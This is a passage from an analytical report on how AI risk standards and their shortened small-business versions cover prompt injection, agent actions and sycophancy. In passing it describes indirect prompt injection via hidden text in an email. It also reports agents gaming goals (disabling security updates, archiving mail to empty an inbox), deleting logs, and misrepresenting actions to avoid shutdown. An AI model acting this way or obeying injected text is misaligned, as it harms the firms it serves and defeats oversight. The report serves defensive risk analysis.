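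To measure the cost of flattery, researchers could recruit owners who faced a real decision, such as a price rise, and record which way they were leaning. They would then randomly assign each owner a chatbot, a human adviser, both or neither, and compare profits and staff departures a year later. The study would need many firms, because one year's profit at a twelve-person business depends on many other things. It would also need both an ordinary chatbot and a franker one, to separate the harm of flattery from the benefit of getting any advice at all.

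## Do the full standards cover model behavior?

Small-business frameworks may leave out prompt injection, unrequested agent actions and sycophancy because these were cut when longer texts were shortened, or because the longer texts never covered them. The reason differs for each failure and also depends on whether a text names the failure or only requires a procedure that might uncover it.

### NIST's framework

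NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* came out in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT. NIST wrote it for organizations of every size. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (understand the system and its context), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). It also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

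A mailbox agent that archives unanswered mail is not reliable, so in a sense the framework covers it. But the characteristics describe a good system, not the ways a system goes wrong. The functions are divided into many smaller items, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) notes that these describe activities rather than risks. One item, for example, asks organizations to have a way of shutting down AI systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. That would help the accounting firm after somebody found the eleven emails in the archive, but it gives nobody a reason to look there.

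By June 2026 NIST had posted a notice on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page that it was revising the framework, and in August it still described the new version as in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would add nothing about agents or sycophancy. However, NIST always planned to update the text as the technology changed, so the new version may cover more than the White House asked for.

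### The twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile

NIST published a companion document in July 2024 for systems that generate text, images and other content. This Generative AI Profile, or NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) in its main title, is much more specific. It lists twelve risks:

1. Easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
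2. Confabulation, or false content that a model presents confidently
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Loss of data privacy, including leakage
5. Environmental impacts
6. Harmful bias, and output that is too uniform
7. "Human-AI configuration", or poor arrangements between people and AI systems, including over-reliance
8. Damage to information integrity, such as the spread of disinformation
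9. Weaker information security, including attacks on AI systems themselves
10. Infringement of intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. Outside components, such as data or models, that an organization cannot trace or has not vetted

The profile covers prompt injection under information security. It defines the direct and indirect forms and reports that researchers had already used the indirect form to steal proprietary data and run malicious code. An author who read that page in 2024 would have known enough to warn a small firm about the supplier's email.

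The remedy is less suitable for a small firm. The profile recommends red-teaming, a structured exercise in which people try to make a system fail, and lists prompt injection among the attacks to test. NIST notes that the quality of the results depends on the testers' expertise and that exercises with ordinary users can work better in large groups. A twelve-person accounting firm has neither security experts nor a large group of testers.

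Sycophancy is missing from the profile. The nearest risk is over-reliance, which the profile links to automation bias, or excessive deference to automated systems. But sycophancy is a fault in the system's answers rather than in how people use it. The profile suggests surveying users about their satisfaction with AI content and whether they think it authentic, but a flattering model would probably do well on the satisfaction questions.

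The profile also barely covers agents. The phrase "autonomous agents" occurs once, in a long list of security threats. An appendix briefly mentions "misalignment between systems and users" and suggests acceptable-use policies to reduce it. The bibliography includes a 2023 report on language models that deceive their users under pressure, but none of the profile's twelve risk definitions covers that behavior.

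NIST limited the profile to risks that already had empirical evidence, and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. It was reasonable to leave out office agents on that basis in mid-2024, when few businesses had any. The limit is a weaker explanation for the omission of sycophancy, which Sharma and colleagues had already documented in 2023.

The profile's working group also focused on four subjects: governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). Many of the suggested actions therefore concern watermarks and the origins of data. These actions matter to a company that publishes images but would not help the accounting firm control its mailbox.

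### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, takes a different approach from the profile. It governs an organization's processes, not any particular AI system (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). Its main clauses follow the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and improving as ISO's standards for quality and information security. An organization must assess its AI risks and the impact of systems that could seriously affect people or society.

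Four annexes follow the main clauses:

- Annex A sets out 38 controls under nine objectives.
- Annex B explains how to put the controls into practice.
- Annex C lists sources of risk specific to AI, such as a model whose performance drifts over time or whose decisions nobody can explain.
- Annex D deals with use in different sectors.

Annex C comes closest to describing how a model misbehaves. The controls in Annex A are mostly things for an organization to do. Galdon Clavell and colleagues ran into this difference when they tried to match their own list of risks to the standard. They declined to treat one control, conducting an impact assessment, as equivalent to the risk of discrimination, because "a harm and an activity are not the same kind of thing".

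ISO/IEC 42001 certification typically lasts three years, with an audit each year. Few firms of twelve people are likely to apply, but their software vendors may. Be Structured's framework has owners ask which security and compliance certificates a vendor holds. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be a good sign that the vendor manages AI in an organized way, but it would not show that the vendor's agent resists prompt injection.

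### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It prohibits some practices, places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, sets transparency rules for some others, and leaves most of the rest largely unregulated. A firm's duties also depend on its role. A provider develops a system or puts it on the market, while a deployer uses one in its work. The accounting firm would be a deployer if it operated in the EU.

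Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. The Act thus names over-reliance, as NIST's profile does, but not sycophancy. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its list of attacks includes inputs designed to make a model err, which is broad enough to include prompt injection, although the Act does not use the term.

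Most of these duties would not apply to the accounting firm's AI systems. A system counts as high-risk mainly if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education and credit scoring. A tool that ranks job applicants would qualify, so the Act would cover the case of an applicant who hides instructions in a CV. An agent that answers a small firm's mail is not on the list, even if it can open every client's tax return. Dhiman cites legal scholars who criticize the Act for relying on a fixed list instead of measuring how likely and severe the harm is in practice.

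The dates have moved as well:

| Provisions | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices and staff AI literacy | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| New bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) |
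| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

EU negotiators agreed on the last three dates in May 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. For now, the literacy duty is the most relevant to an ordinary office. It concerns how well staff understand AI but does not specify which failures they should know about. A firm could train everyone on data leakage and false answers without mentioning that a chatbot may flatter them.

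### How well the standards match newer risks

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their list of risks with 18 standards, laws and other frameworks. The table shows the best match they found in each of four texts.

| Category of risk | NIST framework | NIST profile | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and confidentiality | Close | Close | Close | Close |
| Security and misuse | Close | Close | Close | Close |
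| Reliability | Close | Close | Close | Close |
| Agentic AI | Weak | None | None | Weak |

A close match means that at least one risk in the category corresponds closely to something in the text, so the security row does not show that all four texts mention prompt injection. The comparison comes from Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems and has an interest in showing that existing standards are incomplete. Its auditors did the matching and consider it tentative. Still, the result for agents agrees with NIST's profile and with Dhiman's conclusion that all three organizations' texts are falling further behind agentic AI.

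The likely reason is that standards bodies and legislatures take years to agree on a text, while by Eticas's account agents went from novelty to common product in about eighteen months. The close matches for agents were mainly in specialized documents from 2025 and 2026. These include a top-ten list of risks for agentic applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software security flaws, and an unofficial agent profile for NIST's framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. An author who looked only at the best-known standards would have missed both.

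### What US federal documents mention

Hung and colleagues studied 684 US federal documents, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance, whose latest major activity was between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. Their results show whether the same pattern extends beyond a few famous standards. In the table, "in depth" means that a document got the top coverage score for describing specific measures.

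| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Share of all 684 | In depth | Share of mentions in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
| Privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 13.3% | 25 | 27.5% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12.0% | 24 | 29.3% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
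| Risks from several agents interacting | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

Prompt injection belongs under system security, although a document can mention security without mentioning injection. Specification gaming belongs under AI pursuing its own goals, a category that covers systems acting against what their designers or users want. Sycophancy has no category of its own, and the nearest is again overreliance, which describes the user's behavior.

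More of the federal documents mention unreliable systems than mention privacy. Ten of the fourteen small-business frameworks also include a measure on accuracy. Both groups contain much less about systems that work well but do something their users did not want.

Most of the difference is in whether a document mentions a risk at all. About 26% of the documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals describe specific measures, roughly the same share as for privacy. That comparison is rough because one group has only 38 documents. Only nine documents mention multi-agent risks, too few to conclude much from the one that covers them in detail. For every risk in the study, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it covered it in detail. A small firm's one-line warning about security is therefore similar to much of what the federal government writes.

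Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more attention when they fit an established regulatory category. Privacy and security have their own laws, agencies and specialists. The neglected risks tend to be technically complex or indirect, or to have no one clearly responsible for them. This explanation seems plausible for the omissions in small-business frameworks too.

These counts may be too high, including those for the risks that already look neglected. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned all the scores, and MIT found that AI scoring tended to count a risk as covered when a document contained only general language about governance.

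Many of the documents are also proposals that may never become law, and the study gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. One of the enacted texts concerns a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and has no obvious reason to discuss misbehaving agents. The study leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as consumer protection rules. Few consultants are likely to base a two-page office policy on congressional bills, so the study is better evidence of what governments notice than of where small-business frameworks get their content.

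### Naming a failure or requiring a process

NIST's profile names prompt injection, so a reader learns that the attack exists. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment, where a reader who already knows about the attack could list it. A large company can reach the same result with either document because it has staff who follow security research. The results are likely to differ at a small business where the office manager does the assessment between other duties.

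Suppose she starts with the mailbox agent. She records its purpose, the data it handles and the people it affects. She then lists what could go wrong: a reply sent to the wrong client, a wrong tax deadline and a stolen password. She thinks of these because she has seen all three happen. She rates each risk for likelihood and severity, assigns someone to watch it and sets a date for the next review. Her assessment is careful and, as far as she can tell, complete, but it omits instructions hidden in white text in a stranger's email and an agent that empties the inbox by archiving everything in it.

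The process still helps because it has given the agent an owner and a review date, so the firm might discover the archived emails after a few months instead of a year. NIST's profile includes similar general actions, such as looking for unforeseen failures and consulting outside experts about emerging risks. An expert could explain what the office manager doesn't know, if the firm could afford one and she knew to ask.

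Standards bodies have a good reason to prefer processes to lists of failures. A list goes out of date, as NIST's did on agents within two years, while an instruction to look for new risks remains correct. Dhiman notes that NIST's main framework describes outcomes instead of prescribing methods so that it can stay useful as technology changes. But readers who don't know what to look for would benefit more from a short, dated list of named failures, even if someone had to replace it every year.

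### How much of the omission begins in the sources?

NIST's Generative AI Profile described indirect prompt injection in July 2024, but eleven of the fourteen small-business frameworks, all from 2025 or 2026, never mention it. These frameworks either did not use the profile or left that part out. The profile's length may partly explain the omission, because the attack takes up one paragraph in about sixty pages with more than 200 suggested actions.

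Sycophancy, by contrast, is mostly missing from the sources themselves. NIST's profile leaves it out, the EU Act comes no closer than automation bias, and the MIT project has no category for it. A faithful summary of these sources could omit sycophancy, so it is unsurprising that all fourteen frameworks do.

Coverage of unrequested agent actions falls in between and depends mostly on when a text was published. The well-known texts from 2023 and 2024 contained almost nothing specific for a framework author to copy, which helps explain why only two of the fourteen frameworks give a measure. Better material has appeared since then, including the OWASP list and the guidance on agents that five countries' cyber agencies issued in 2026. If a framework that a firm downloads today has no rule for agents, a lack of source material no longer explains the omission.

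## What is lost when a standard is shortened for small firms?

Most small-business frameworks leave out failures that longer texts describe, so some content must be lost when a standard is rewritten for a different audience. Outsiders can rarely see where it was lost. Australia is an exception because its government publishes both long and short advice on AI and, in one case, an item-by-item record of the rewriting.

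### Two guides from one agency

*Artificial intelligence for small business* is an eleven-page guide to the security risks of cloud-based AI tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and a national council of small-business organizations. NCSC-NZ presents the guide in New Zealand on a web page titled *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026), dated January 14.

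The guide covers three risks: data leaks and privacy breaches, unreliable or manipulated output, and weaknesses at suppliers. It ends with a checklist of nine statements for an owner to tick, none of which mentions prompt injection or agents. Four cover what data the firm can safely share with the tool, what data the tool collects and where it goes, who owns the data, and whether the vendor will train models on it. The other five cover the general benefits and risks of AI, fact-checking, staff training, the vendor's commitment to security, and the procedure for a security incident.

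About four months later, the same agency and its partners in four other countries issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which has a whole section on behavior. In one example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts. The section also describes AI systems that give false information, hide what they can do, or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. It mentions behavior that people would interpret as sycophantic, but only in one sentence and without an example.

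Another of its scenarios would be relevant to a small office. An insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, and the company loses the records it would need to investigate the insider.

The small-business guide came out before the joint guidance, so it can't be a shortened version of it. They also cover different subjects, ordinary cloud tools in the guide and agents in the joint guidance. Comparing them shows only what one agency chose to tell two audiences within a few months.

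The agency has not always been clear about its audience. In January 2024, ASD's ACSC (2024) announced earlier guidance on using AI for "medium businesses to large organisations", but the web page was labeled as suitable for small businesses too. By August 2026, in its statement on the gym case, it was warning small firms, among others, about specification gaming. An owner who had read only the January guide would have first met the idea in that statement.

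### A definition gets narrower

The main text of the small-business guide describes prompt injection as malicious inputs disguised as legitimate requests, which is broad enough to include an email. The glossary defines it more narrowly, as malicious instructions in "user inputs", and gives the example of a hacker who tricks a chatbot into revealing confidential data.

The joint guidance covers more routes. ASD's ACSC and its partners explained that an attacker can put instructions in the text the model reads from web searches and other outside sources.

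The difference could mislead an office manager at the invented accounting firm. Only staff give instructions to its mailbox agent, so she could reasonably conclude from the glossary that this attack wasn't her problem, but the supplier's email showed that it was. A generous reader could count the sender of an email as a user of the agent, but few owners would think of a stranger that way.

NIST's Generative AI Profile already contained a wider definition, and the glossary had room to add the ten words "or in emails, files and web pages the AI reads".

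### Ten guardrails become six practices

The best example of one framework derived from another starts with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which set out ten "guardrails" for organizations that use AI. In October 2025 these became six practices in the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). The Centre issued one version, *Foundations*, for organizations such as small firms and charities, and another, *Implementation practices*, for governance professionals and technical experts.

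According to the National AI Centre, technical experts and companies further along with AI said during consultation that they valued the original standard, but most industry participants wanted advice that was more accessible and easier to act on, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also presented the new version as a response to requests for "clearer, simpler and more actionable advice".

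The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* contains 116 numbered items. *Foundations*, the shortened version, has 30, with 13 under "getting started" and 17 under "next steps". The table matches the guardrails to *Foundations* by subject.

| Guardrail (2024) | Getting started (2025) | Next steps (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability and training | Name an overall owner and write a policy | Name and train a person for each system |
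| 2. Risk management | Screen for uses that need extra attention | Assess and control the risks of each use; allow for how agents differ |
| 3. Data governance and cybersecurity | Extend existing practices to AI | None |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Ask suppliers for proof of testing; test and monitor | Stress-test against deliberate attempts to break the system; consider independent tests |
| 5. Human control | Match oversight to the stakes; provide ways to override the system | Train the people who oversee it |
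| 6. Telling people about AI | Disclose its use | Explain outcomes to those affected |
| 7. Challenging decisions | Set up channels for complaints | Look for patterns in feedback |
| 8. Information from suppliers | Only the request for proof of testing | Settle who is responsible for what |
| 9. Records | Keep an AI register | Document capabilities and limitations |
| 10. Affected people and fairness | Assess the impact on them | Consult them early and often |

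The shortened standard still addresses every guardrail, so it covers more than most of the fourteen frameworks, but it changes the order of work. A firm extends its data and security practices to AI at the start but can leave agents and deliberate attacks until later. If the firm never reaches the next steps, its program will look much like the frameworks that cover mainly data and access, even though the shortened standard is broader.

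Some of the lost detail concerns testing. The 2024 standard required measurable acceptance criteria, each linked to at least one potential harm. *Foundations* instead has the firm decide how to test whether the system performs as the firm wants. If the office manager wants an empty inbox, the mailbox agent passes her test when the inbox is empty at the end of the day. Under the 2024 standard, she would have had to start with a potential harm, such as a tax authority never getting a reply, and check for it. That check would have exposed the archived emails, but only if she had thought of that harm.

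The 2024 standard also described over-reliance on AI output as a key risk that may change as users become more familiar with a system. *Foundations* includes over-reliance in a list of possible impacts and mentions it again in a later step about explaining a system's limitations. It omits the remark about familiarity, which was the closest either text came to addressing a case like the accounting partner who asks a friendly chatbot for advice every day.

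But *Foundations* also has some advantages over the older standard. It notes that AI might interpret an instruction differently from what the person intended, which the older standard said only abstractly, in an item about documentation. It also mentions agents, which the guardrails do not. The older text had organizations document their "intervention requirements", whereas *Foundations* requires clear points at which someone can pause, override, roll back or shut down a system, which an office manager could act on the same day.

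Dividing the guidance into two versions also means that a firm may choose the wrong one. The current web edition of *Guidance for AI adoption* recommends *Foundations* to teams that are new to AI governance or use AI in low-risk ways, and the longer version to those with mature governance, technical skills or high-risk uses. The accounting firm fits both descriptions, because it is new to governance and has no technical staff, but its agent can open every client's tax return. Such firms are the most likely to choose wrongly, because recognizing a high-risk use takes some of the knowledge that the longer version provides.

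### From testing to asking the vendor

Responsibility for testing moved when the standard was rewritten. The 2024 standard was mainly for deployers rather than developers, and it required deployers to include adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, for any system based on a large language model.

The National AI Centre's crosswalk, an appendix to *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), matches this item to one in *Implementation practices* that requires acceptance criteria and testing before launch but doesn't mention red-teaming. Red-teaming appears elsewhere in *Implementation practices*, among tests for "jailbreaking or prompt manipulation" (jailbreaking means using prompts to get a model to break its safety rules). But the National AI Centre marked those tests as being for developers of general-purpose AI.

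*Foundations* splits the old duty into two. At the start, a firm buying an AI system asks the supplier for proof of proper testing. Later, the firm stress-tests its own system to make sure the controls work when someone deliberately tries to get around them.

The National AI Centre also names NIST's Generative AI Profile among its sources, so one can follow prompt injection through several stages:

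- In NIST's profile, the attack has a name, two forms and a description of the damage.
- In *Implementation practices*, it is "prompt manipulation", one of several things for developers to test.
- In *Foundations*, it has no name and is at most one of the ways in which someone might try to break a system.

An owner who reads only *Foundations* has no term to search for and no reason to think of email.

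Moving the testing to the developer was still sensible, because a testing rule that no small firm can follow wouldn't protect anyone. "Ask for proof" is a good translation because it turns a technical duty into a question any buyer can ask a salesperson.

A vendor can test only its own part. It can measure how often the agent obeys hidden text in an email, but it can't know that this firm will connect the agent to client folders or tell it to leave no messages waiting. The 2024 standard dealt with this by having customers and suppliers agree who would monitor the system, who would handle faults and when a person should step in. It recommended putting these terms in the contract. *Foundations* makes settling responsibilities a next step. A small firm that accepts a vendor's standard terms online may have little chance to negotiate, but it could at least find out which of these jobs the vendor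 doesn't do.

In its small-business guide, ASD's ACSC gives vendors a similar role after something has gone wrong, advising owners to contact the vendor first about problems with AI tools. That is reasonable for a malfunction. But if the office manager called about the eleven archived emails, the vendor might find that the agent had permission to archive mail and that there was no technical fault.

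Some of the crosswalk's entries point to items that don't exist, such as 2.4.2 and 3.5.2. Judging by the wording, the matching items are at 2.3.2 and 3.4.2, so the appendix probably follows the numbering of an earlier draft. To find out what became of an old item, readers have to compare the sentences themselves. Even so, none of the fourteen frameworks' publishers is known to have released anything as useful for tracing an omission.

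### Familiar headings for unfamiliar risks

People who adapt standards for small firms often put a new risk under a familiar heading. The agency's small-business guide groups prompt injection with made-up answers under unreliable and manipulated output. Its real-life example is a lawyer who submitted false, AI-generated cases to a court in 2025.

The heading affects which remedy seems natural. If the danger is a bad answer, the owner should check the answer. But in the supplier's email attack, the agent's answer about the invoice might have been accurate. The damage came from the attachment, so fact-checking the answer would not have helped.

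The checklist similarly reduces NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to security. It asks owners to verify the vendor's commitment to security, for example through a "recognised cyber security compliance framework", and gives ISO 27001, an information security standard, and NIST's framework as examples. But security is only one part of NIST's framework. An owner could accept a security certificate as equivalent and never learn that NIST's framework also covers whether the system works reliably.

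The next small-business guide from ASD's ACSC, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), also kept to familiar risks. It came out on July 6, two months after the joint guidance on agents, and covers hackers who use AI to find weaknesses in websites and attack many victims at once. These attacks threaten even firms that use no AI, but the guide does not cover a firm's own AI agents.

There is a good argument for using existing categories, and the joint guidance advises organizations to manage AI security within their established cybersecurity frameworks. At a bank, this means adding prompt injection to a list that specialists already work through. But an office whose security program consists of passwords, backups and a phone number for the IT provider has no such list, so the new risk can be filed under general cybersecurity and overlooked.

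### In the text but not on the checklist

The main text of the small-business guide describes prompt injection and, alongside it, recommends that firms keep a person involved in high-stakes decisions, watch AI systems for unusual behavior, and regularly review any process that relies on AI. All three would help against the supplier's email, but none is on the checklist. The only checklist item from this part of the guide is about fact-checking.

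Suppose the office manager goes through the checklist for the mailbox agent. She knows which information the firm may share with the agent, where the vendor stores it, who owns it and whether the vendor trains on it. The vendor has a security certificate, the staff have taken a course, and she has written down whom to call after an incident. She also knows how to check a tax deadline. She ticks all nine boxes, and all her answers are still true when the criminal's email arrives.

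The first statement on the list, that the owner understands the benefits and risks of AI, arguably covers injection for someone who has read the whole guide, but a checklist is most useful to someone who doesn't remember all of it. The checklist is also the part that an IT provider can most easily copy into a client's policy, and the copy would not include the explanation of the attack.

### When short guides go out of date

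The small-business guide, which has a 2025 copyright notice, was already out of date when it appeared because its one worked example is a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Its advice is sound for that product: collect little data, choose a reputable vendor, and have a qualified person review legal, medical or financial answers before anyone acts on them. But the mailbox agent sends its reply before a qualified person can review it.

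A guide for small firms can cover agents. In March 2026 the Cyber Readiness Institute, which also writes for small and medium-sized businesses, published *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes*, a guide devoted to agents that describes the change from systems that answer questions to systems that plan tasks and use software. It appeared two months before the joint guidance, so small firms did not have to wait for governments to write a longer version. Its subtitle still focuses on familiar risks, promising the benefits of agents without more "cyber risks and data exposure".

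Long standards go out of date as well, but their publishers usually tell readers. The page for Australia's 2024 standard now has a notice that directs visitors to the newer guidance. If a consultant had written a two-page policy based on the standard's ten guardrails and emailed it to clients in early 2025, that policy would have no such notice. It would stay in each firm's shared folder, and the firm wouldn't know it was out of date until someone checked.

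### NIST's guides for small businesses

If shortening goes wrong so easily, one might hope that the publisher of a source standard would write the short version itself. NIST (2024) does this for several of its publications, on a web page of quick-start guides for small businesses. When NIST updated the page in November 2025, it listed four:

- a guide to the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, for firms with modest security plans or none
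- a guide to the Risk Management Framework, for small and under-resourced organizations
- a guide to the Privacy Framework
- an introduction to protecting controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government data.

None was about AI. The second covers the Risk Management Framework, which is for information security and privacy programs and is easy to confuse with the AI Risk Management Framework.

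NIST has since drafted a quick-start guide called *Using AI for CSF 2.0 Analysis and Reporting*, open for comment until October 15, 2026. It covers using AI to do work under the Cybersecurity Framework but doesn't explain how to govern AI. NIST may have added other guides since November 2025, and the page invited readers to suggest missing ones.

In November 2025, nearly three years after NIST released the AI framework, a small American firm could not have found a short official version on that page. Consultancies, IT providers and software vendors wrote their own short versions, and NIST was not responsible for checking them.

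### A framework that NIST has not released

Some of what vendors wrote isn't based on any real standard. CallSphere, which sells AI agents that answer the phone, has published at least two pages about a "NIST AI RMF 2.0". Its *SMB Founder Playbook*, for founders of small and medium-sized businesses, says the new version has already "shipped" and includes risk categories for autonomous decisions, tool use and multi-agent systems, along with companion playbooks for healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure. Its *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update* says version 2.0 is only a draft, which NIST published on April 8, 2026, with a profile for agents and a comparison with the EU AI Act.

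They can't both be right, and NIST's site supports neither. In June 2026, NIST's page for the framework listed no version 2.0, but it did list a concept note, released on April 7, for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The dates are only a day apart, so the second CallSphere page may be a garbled account of that note. In August, NIST still described the revised framework as in progress. I.S. Partners, a consultancy, correctly told its readers that NIST had not formally released anything called "AI RMF 2.0".

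The CallSphere pages also seem carelessly produced. One explains each claim by repeating it. The other addresses buyers in "Washington DC, IL", and where it promises the important details, it has what look like leftover instructions to a writer, such as to include concrete numbers "where reported". To its credit, the playbook advises founders to read the primary source before doing anything else, and a founder who tried would have discovered the problem.

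Inventing content does a different kind of harm from omitting it. A curious owner whose framework doesn't mention agents might look for guidance elsewhere, but one who believes that a federal framework now covers them has less reason to look, and might be reassured by a vendor that claimed to follow it. The invented categories for agents and tool use are also plausible because critics of version 1.0 find them missing, so the claim is most convincing to readers who know a little about the subject.

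Two pages from one company are too small a sample to show how common this is, but they give an owner good reason to take a minute to check a vendor's summary of a standard against the publisher's own site before relying on it.

### What research on management ideas adds

Scholars of organizations were studying this kind of rewriting long before chatbots. In *Travels of Ideas* (1996), Barbara Czarniawska and Bernward Joerges argued that management ideas change at each step as they spread, and that the people who receive them make much of the change. Someone turns an idea into an object that can travel, such as a text or a model, and people elsewhere turn it back into action that makes sense to them.

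In *Knowledge Transfer as Translation* (2016), Kjell Arne Røvik calls these changes copying, adding, omitting and altering. All four occur in the Australian texts. *Foundations* copies the rule about an overall owner, adds a mention of agents, and omits the link between tests and harms. The small-business guide alters NIST's framework by treating it as a cybersecurity standard.

These labels describe what happened, but they don't help predict which content will be lost. Røvik's argument about skill is more helpful. He argues that a good translator has to understand both the place an idea comes from and the place it is going. An IT provider knows what a twelve-person office can manage but may never have studied how models behave. NIST knows the risks of AI well but has not yet written about them for an office that size. A security agency and a small-business council helped write the Australian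 small-business guide, which may explain why it mentions prompt injection when most of the fourteen frameworks do not.

An older theory explains why nobody may notice a poor translation. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because others expect them to, and that the daily work can continue much as before. If a client asks whether the accounting firm has an AI policy, the firm can honestly say yes with a two-page document. The client is unlikely to ask whether the policy covers hidden instructions in email, so the firm has little reason to pay for a better one.

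There is some evidence of such a gap in Australia. The National AI Centre cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had adopted the relevant practices. Confidence in responsible AI had also fallen among organizations with 20 to 99 employees. These findings fit Meyer and Rowan only loosely, because agreeing with a survey statement is easier than adopting a policy. Firms may also fail to act because they lack time or money, not because they care only about appearances.

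Their theory still affects how much a better text could achieve. Suppose the IT provider added paragraphs on prompt injection and unrequested actions to the accounting firm's policy. If the office manager filed the new version but didn't change the agent's settings, the agent would still have access to every client folder while reading every email from strangers.

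## Is the focus on data leakage a mistake?

An author with two pages to fill might leave out prompt injection, unrequested agent actions and sycophancy on purpose. The strongest case for doing so has five premises:

1. Leaks are the most common way AI harms small firms.
2. Privacy law already imposes duties and penalties for leaks.
3. The remedies are cheap and well known.
4. Few small firms use agents, so most have no AI system that could act on its own.
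5. Staff will read a short policy and ignore a long one, so each added risk crowds out a more urgent one.

The evidence supports some of these reasons much better than others. Together they justify putting leakage first in most small firms' policies, but not leaving out everything else.

### Are leaks the most common harm?

Many employees are careless with data. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) reported that 48% of Australian employees who use AI admitted to breaking company policy with it, for example by uploading sensitive information to free public tools. (University of Melbourne and KPMG's 2025 summary of the Australian results, which has the same title, gives 44%.) Some of these people were probably thinking of older confidentiality rules, since only 30% of employees said their employer had a policy on generative AI.

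*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) found similar results worldwide. Of the employees surveyed, 48% had put company information, such as financial or customer records, into a public AI tool. Small firms have the same problem. In the Pax8 survey that Mousicos described, 35% of the AI-engaged businesses had discovered unapproved AI in the previous six months.

But the Australian results also count against the first premise. More employees (59%) said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, and 57% said they had relied on its output without checking it. Not every upload or mistake does harm, because nobody may look at the file and a colleague may catch the mistake. Still, wrong output seems to be at least as common a problem as leakage.

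Most of the fourteen frameworks address wrong output. The survey provides little evidence about the failures the frameworks omit, because Gillespie and colleagues asked what employees had done, not whether an agent had exceeded its instructions. They collected the answers between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, so the data is also getting old.

Official figures on actual breaches are less alarming. DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 43% of British businesses noticed a breach or attack within a year, mostly phishing. Of those, 2% said someone had altered, destroyed or taken personal data, or less than 1% of all businesses. The median cost of the most disruptive incident was zero, although 5% of affected micro and small firms estimated it at £4,000 or more.

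The results of a survey by Proton, which sells privacy software, are much worse. Tom Quinn reported that 26% of its respondents, all from companies with fewer than 250 employees, had suffered a material breach. Of those, 46% lost data, or about 12% of all the companies surveyed. The two surveys define breaches differently, which may explain part of the gap. Neither figure counts leaks through a firm's own AI tools separately, so neither can show that such leaks are the leading AI harm.

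### What the incident counts leave out

Australia's incident counts are unusually useful because businesses and agencies covered by its Privacy Act must report serious data breaches to the regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* reports 1,205 notifications for the year, 716 of them involving malicious or criminal activity. Legal, accounting and management firms sent 81. In October, OAIC (2026) announced that notifications were still rising.

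IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* attributes 194 of the 670 notifications from the second half of 2025 to human error. But the most common errors have little to do with AI. Sparke Helmore's *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard* lists the top three as emails to the wrong person (44% of human-error breaches), unintended publication (22%) and failing to use the BCC field (9%). Going by these figures, the accounting firm is more likely to have to report a misaddressed email than a payroll file pasted into a chatbot. The figures may undercount chatbot leaks, though, because people who receive a misaddressed email often say so, while nobody may notice the pasted file.

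More importantly here, the counts are biased toward harms that the law requires organizations to report. The scheme covers only breaches likely to cause serious harm. According to All IT Services' *Record 2025 data breach notifications*, it broadly applies to businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million, plus health providers and a few other groups. Many small firms therefore never appear in the figures, even if they have a serious breach.

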